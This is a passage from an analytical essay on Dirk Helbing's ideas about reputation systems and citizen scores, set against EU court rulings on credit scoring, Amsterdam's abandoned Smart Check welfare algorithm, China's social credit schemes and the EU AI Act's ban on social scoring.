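The social network Bluesky has shown since 2023 that selectable filters are technically possible. Anybody can build a feed that selects and orders posts by its own rules, and users can subscribe to it, share it or "like" it. This is close to the system Helbing described for news. But a feed's creator does not have to publish its code, so users may not know why it recommends a post.

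New users also start with feeds that Bluesky has chosen, and people often keep the default settings. The starting filter could therefore matter more than the thousands of alternatives. It would matter even more for a borrower, who may compare loans only a few times in her life and has little chance to learn which filter serves her well.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, have a deeper objection to regulation by reputation. In 2013 Tim O'Reilly, a Silicon Valley publisher, proposed that governments replace some of their rules and inspections with data and ratings. His example was Uber, whose passengers rate their drivers and so remove the bad ones. Cristianini and Scantamburlo reply that drivers rated below 4.6 out of 5 can lose access to some of Uber's services, and that some put up with badly behaved passengers for fear of a bad review.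 Uber decides what the passengers' ratings mean and what follows from them.

They argue that any such system creates a powerful intermediary. If it publishes its formula, people will learn to game it, and if it keeps the formula secret, people cannot work out how to improve their position. Leaving also becomes harder as more people join, which they call "gravitational pull". Helbing's data purse could exert this pull as more applicants open theirs to banks.

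Helbing's proposal avoids some of these dangers because it has no single official score. Cristianini and Scantamburlo think several separate scores would be safer than one that combines everything. But somebody would still have to run the platform, verify identities, choose the starting filters and punish cheats. Helbing does not want to leave this to companies. He proposes new institutions, which he compares to public libraries and schools. A public body with that much control over personal data would need strict legal limits.

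### What the law can add

In 2010, Helbing and Balietti had seen a larger role for the law. In their paper on social data mining, they called for protection against discrimination based on private data, efficient compensation for victims, class actions, and fines well above the profit from selling data without permission. They also proposed a "Privacy-Safe Badge" for websites. Users would rate the companies that displayed it, and an institution would inspect those with bad ratings and could withdraw the badge. Combining ratings with inspections is more convincing than the 2014 essay's remedy, because inspectors can use the ratings to decide which companies to check and then act on what they find.

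European courts have since strengthened the legal protections. One case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. According to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whom Cristianini and Scantamburlo quote, it holds ratings on three quarters of Germans, and living in a cheap neighbourhood can lower a person's grade. A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it would not reveal how it weighted her data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. EU law allows such decisions only under certain conditions and normally gives people the right to contest them.

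The second case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of a credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data. A complicated formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. If the agency claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

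These rulings offer the woman with the car lease an explanation that can show her whether a bank's program misjudged her for repaying early. Public testing can show only that the program misjudges many people who do so. The rulings have also increased the pressure on credit agencies to use methods that people can understand. SCHUFA, which had promised more transparency before the first ruling, developed a simpler score based on twelve criteria and scheduled its launch for 2026. Consumers can use the criteria to work out how their score is calculated.

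However, the court did not set a maximum error rate, and people still have to notice a problem and pursue it. They can claim damages if a company breaks data protection law, but a company can misjudge a reliable borrower without breaking it. So the law has not provided the general compensation for false positives that Helbing wanted either.

### An open model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's experience shows what an institution can achieve by being open about its algorithms. The city developed Smart Check to select welfare applications for closer investigation, and later gave unusually full access to journalists from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, who published their findings in June 2025. The program used fifteen characteristics, which did not include nationality or gender, but early tests showed that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality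 more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, and the difference almost disappeared.

In 2023 the city tried the program on about 1,600 real applications. It was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it. Tests on past data had not been enough, and outsiders using Helbing's platform would also mostly test algorithms on stored records. They would have to repeat the tests after a bank or insurer began using its program on new customers.

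Openness worked in Amsterdam because officials measured the errors and were willing to stop. Ratings would have given the applicants little power, since they could not take their claims to a competing welfare office.

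## His later critique of citizen scores

From 2015 on, Helbing turned to criticizing citizen scores. Nobody could avoid these by switching to a competitor, the way a borrower who distrusts one bank can usually try another. His main example was China, and some of what he wrote about it was wrong.

### The manifesto of 2015

Late in 2015 the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* published a manifesto by Helbing and eight co-authors, including the economist Bruno Frey and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur* (Helbing, Frey and colleagues, reprinted 2017) is mainly about "big nudging", the use of personal data to steer people's decisions without their noticing. An English version appeared as Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*

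A box on China presents the citizen score as the extreme case, a single number that depends on a person's internet clicks and political good behaviour and determines credit terms, jobs and travel visas. The score also depends on the behaviour of friends and acquaintances, which the authors call *Sippenhaft*, the German word for punishing people for what their relatives have done. Everybody would have a reason to watch everybody else and avoid people with unusual opinions. In 2014 Helbing had worried that people might press their friends to live more healthily to get cheaper insurance, whereas the pressure described here is political.

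The authors argue that people would no longer decide freely if every wrong choice cost them points. Because no algorithm is free of errors, they expect "a new kind of arbitrariness" that people could hardly defend themselves against. A single scale would also impose one goal on the whole society, which they think would lead to conflict and instability.

The German version of the box describes comprehensive surveillance as something China was planning. The English version makes a stronger claim, that all citizens "are rated" already and that everything they do earns or loses points. The main text of the same English article is more cautious, stating that citizens "will receive" a score according to recent reports.

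Two of the remedies from the 2014 essay return in the manifesto: filters that users can choose and adjust, and reputation systems with several criteria. But the manifesto gives the state a much larger role. In the essay, Helbing treats a regulator as the less effective alternative to reputation. The manifesto adds the enforcement that the essay's remedy lacked, calling for a law that automatically gives people a copy of the data about them, punishment for unauthorised use, a complaints procedure and effective sanctions. It also calls for leading scientific institutions to act as trustees of data and algorithms.

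Helbing may have changed his mind less than this suggests. In *Digital Revolution at a Critical Point* (Helbing, 2019), he again preferred a participatory system to "(over-)regulation". Companies would have to compete for people's trust to access their personal data mailboxes, a new version of the data purse. The manifesto's stronger role for the state may partly reflect his co-authors' views.

### One number for a whole life

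A "super-score" combines ratings from different parts of life, such as credit, health and education. In an interview for Gapski and Packard's 2021 collection, Helbing called such a score a "digital Last Judgement" that only looks objective. He argued that its designers could always have chosen different weights, and that any weights favour some people and disadvantage others.

Suppose Anna scores 90 out of 100 for repaying debts and 40 for voluntary work, while Ben scores 50 and 80. Anna leads by 75 to 59 if repayment makes up 70% of the total score, but Ben leads by 71 to 55 if it makes up 30%.

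Helbing concludes that every such score is unjust. This goes too far, because school exams and tax laws also favour some people, whatever their rules. His argument is stronger against citizen scores than against credit scores. A lender can test different weights against actual repayments and use the ones that predict best. A score for a person's whole conduct doesn't predict anything in particular. The choice between Anna and Ben therefore can't be settled with data, and whoever runs the system decides.

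Helbing also argues that representing a person by a single number violates human dignity, because qualities such as love and creativity cannot be measured adequately. Unlike the essay's formulas, this objection applies even to an error-free score. However, a driving test also ignores love and creativity, and few people find it degrading. A score becomes a problem when people treat it as a judgement of the whole person, or use it to decide matters unrelated to what it measures.

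Some of his other claims in the interview are weaker. He says he traced super-scoring back as far as he could, to intelligence services and fascism, but he gives no evidence for a link with fascism.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, answered the same questions more cautiously. He thinks people can use scoring to restrain the powerful as well as to oppress the weak. He worries most that nobody may be able to trace how a system reached its decision. When a police officer uses pepper spray on a protester, both sides can examine the evidence, but if a program rejects a woman's welfare claim, she may find nothing specific to challenge. This worry is closer to Helbing's 2014 demand for openness than to his later argument from dignity.

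### The lecture dispute and the 95% claim

In a lecture in February 2022, Helbing said that algorithms could control supply chains, feed pigs or even control people, as was already happening to some extent in China. Chinese students took one of his slides as equating them with pigs and circulated it online. He soon faced accusations of racism and fascism, and he and his family received death threats. This account comes from the introduction to an article that he and two colleagues published that May, so it mostly gives his side.

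*Humans Degraded to Data Points* (Helbing, Seele and Beschorner, 2022) discusses profiling, scoring and targeting. Targeting singles out people with certain characteristics for special treatment, from personalised advertisements to police suspicion. One example of scoring is "customer lifetime value", a company's estimate of what a customer is worth to it, which can determine the offers and prices that customer sees. In this case the company treats customers unequally on purpose, whereas the 2014 essay mostly concerned people whom a company had put in the wrong group.

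They also claim that the error rates of such algorithms "can exceed 95 percent". The figure makes sense as the share of flagged people who are innocent, or α in the essay's formulas, and they go on to explain that many innocent people are on the lists of suspects. It can hardly mean that an algorithm is wrong about 95% of the people it checks, because the police could then do very well by reversing its answers. When offenders are rare, even a very accurate algorithm can produce a figure this high, as in the terrorist example. Helbing had made a similar claim in *What's Wrong with AI?*, a 2019 discussion paper, where he put the false positives of predictive policing at "often above 99 percent".

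Neither figure applies to profiling in general. The 2022 article moves directly from suspects to advertising, but people who might buy running shoes, for example, are not rare.

### Are reputation systems any different?

Helbing praises reputation systems and condemns citizen scores, although both collect ratings that affect how people are treated. He was also developing Finance 4.0, or FIN+, an incentive system that would use internet-connected sensors to measure the effects of economic activity and give people immediate local feedback. He thinks money fails because it measures everything on one scale. He wants several scales, so that a community could promote social and environmental goals at the same time.

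The table compares these systems with a citizen score as the manifesto describes it.

| | Ratings of companies | Ratings of raters | Finance 4.0 | Citizen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is rated? | Companies and their products | People and other sources | Activities, and so indirectly people and firms | Every citizen |
| Who sets the criteria? | Each user, through filters | Each user, through filters | Participants, by democratic means | The state or powerful companies |
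| Is there one total? | No | No official one | No, unless people can exchange the rewards | Yes |
| Can people leave? | Companies can't avoid ratings | Yes, by not posting | Unclear | No |
| What depends on it? | Customers and prices | Influence on recommendations | Rewards | Loans, jobs and travel |

Helbing is consistent about rating companies. A bank has no private life or human dignity to protect, and a bad rating makes it lose customers but doesn't take away its rights.

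Ratings of raters are closer to citizen scores because they judge people. In the essay they do little harm, since a person with a bad rating only loses influence over what others read. But a bank might use them to check whether other users consider an applicant honest. The essay has no specific rule against this, though the data purse might let the applicant refuse. The risk would be greater in the 2010 version of the system, which linked all of a person's pseudonyms to one official identity.

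Finance 4.0 raises more doubts. Suppose a town pays its residents one currency for recycling and another for helping elderly neighbours. If people can trade one for the other, the exchange rate weights the two activities against each other, as a super-score would, and a person's total wealth in these currencies becomes a single number. Keeping the currencies separate avoids this, but they still reward conduct that somebody else has chosen. Democratic control helps, but a majority can reward behaviour that a minority has good reasons to reject.

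The manifesto has the same tension. It warns against governing society by feedback, an idea it traces to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, but later recommends "appropriate feedback loops" to bring about desired outcomes. The difference must be who chooses the outcomes and whether people can opt out. The manifesto does say people should be able to log out of networks that combine human and artificial intelligence. With Finance 4.0, that would mean giving up the rewards, and if enough shops priced their goods in the new currencies, few people could afford to leave.

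### What China built

Tarek Besold, an AI researcher, was one of the manifesto's harshest critics. In *Wider Vernunft und besseres Wissen?* (Besold, 2017), he called it alarmist rather than alarming and thought it was harming its own cause. The charge is fair in places. The manifesto says that companies are steering people by remote control with growing success, but then says that manipulation works only partly. The charge applies most clearly to its account of China.

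China's social credit system consists of records, blacklists and local schemes meant to make people and companies trustworthy. Vincent Brussee, an analyst at MERICS, a German research institute on China, argues in *China's social credit score* that a national score for citizens doesn't exist. The system deals mainly with businesses and is fragmented and not very digital. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in late 2016 that it would "explore" a system of personal integrity scores, but its main plans had not mentioned scoring individuals on a large scale.

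Some Chinese cities did score their citizens. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitions to the government and online comments, and Rongcheng for littering and jaywalking. Official media criticised many of these pilots, often because they restricted people's legal rights or had nothing to do with credit. In 2019 the central government said that cities could not use scores to punish citizens. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary in 2021 and limited it to rewards. Few people use the surviving schemes, which Brussee compares to airline loyalty programmes.

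The best evidence for Helbing comes from "Meritown", the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas's name for a Chinese city of a million people. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford summary of their 2024 study, describes rules from 2019 that gave every adult in the city 1,000 points to start with and listed 389 ways to gain or lose points. The best scores brought perks such as lower heating bills, and the worst brought police monitoring. A quarter of the most severe offences were political, and two thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. The weights could also be arbitrary, since 300 hours of voluntary work made up for abusing a family member.

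Only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities had local systems that combined behavioural data with rewards and punishments, and Meritown's rules covered more kinds of behaviour than any other city's. Though unusual, Meritown matches the manifesto's description fairly well. Helbing and his co-authors were right that officials would use such a score for political control, but wrong to present it as national.

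Blacklists have affected people across China. In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, MERICS found that several agencies could punish the same offender together, although only a small number of people and companies were on the lists. Some public schools refused children whose parents had not paid their debts, a form of *Sippenhaft* (punishing people for a relative's offence) that involved no score. Officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that taught in Mandarin. People sometimes had little chance to object. According to a University of Cologne blog, a quarter of the blacklist rules for particular sectors, and most of the provincial ones, had no procedure for notifying the people concerned. Officials were responsible for most of this arbitrariness, since the system relied heavily on human investigations and decisions.

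Public opinion in China was more favourable than the manifesto might suggest. In their introduction, Gapski and Packard report a 2018 online survey of about 2,200 people in which nearly 80% viewed state and commercial social credit systems positively, but only 7% took part in a local government's scheme. In a later survey of students, the share of Chinese respondents who approved of a score based on behaviour fell from 53% to 29% after they read about its advantages and disadvantages.

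Since then, the central government has tried to make the system more uniform. A 2025 guideline bans the excessive use of personal data in credit evaluations, according to Beijing Review, a state magazine. In spring 2026 the State Council's General Office released an *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), which covers companies but not private citizens. The law firm CMS notes that companies do not yet have a unified score either, but expects one to follow. New rules on how companies can have negative records removed took effect on 1 April, according to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025). A national social credit law was still a draft in January, according to NPC Observer's page on the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*.

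Brussee thinks the attention to an imaginary score distracts from more invasive surveillance, and recent events support him. In *China* (Chinese Human Rights Defenders, 2026), published on 4 December, a network of activists warns that new rules for a national digital identity system will probably erode what is left of online anonymity. The government would then have little need to score everyone else, because it could identify its critics directly.

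### The EU's ban on social scoring

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some forms of social scoring since February 2025. The ban applies to governments and companies, and covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or by their known or predicted personal characteristics. Such scoring is prohibited if it leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

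The EU AI Act classes AI credit scoring as "high-risk", which means stricter requirements but no ban, so a bank may still use an applicant's repayment record to decide on a loan. A city that used AI to deny housing to people with parking fines would probably break the law.

The ban remains in force in 2026, and the list of prohibited practices has grown. On 2 December the EU added AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The maximum fine is the same as for social scoring: 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

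The EU's rule is narrower than Helbing's position. He objects to reducing a person to one number at all, whereas the Act allows such numbers as long as their use is proportionate and related to the data behind them. The rule is closer to Gert Wagner's view that a score becomes more dangerous the further its use is from its proper purpose. It is also easier to apply, because a court can assess how a score affects someone more easily than it can decide whether a number offends human dignity.

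It might not have stopped Meritown, though. The Act generally does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules written by people, so a fixed table of 389 rules could fall outside it. Schemes that only give rewards may also escape, because the ban covers only unfavourable treatment. If a town gave most residents a discount for good behaviour, the rest would pay more than their neighbours but might find it hard to prove that they had been punished.
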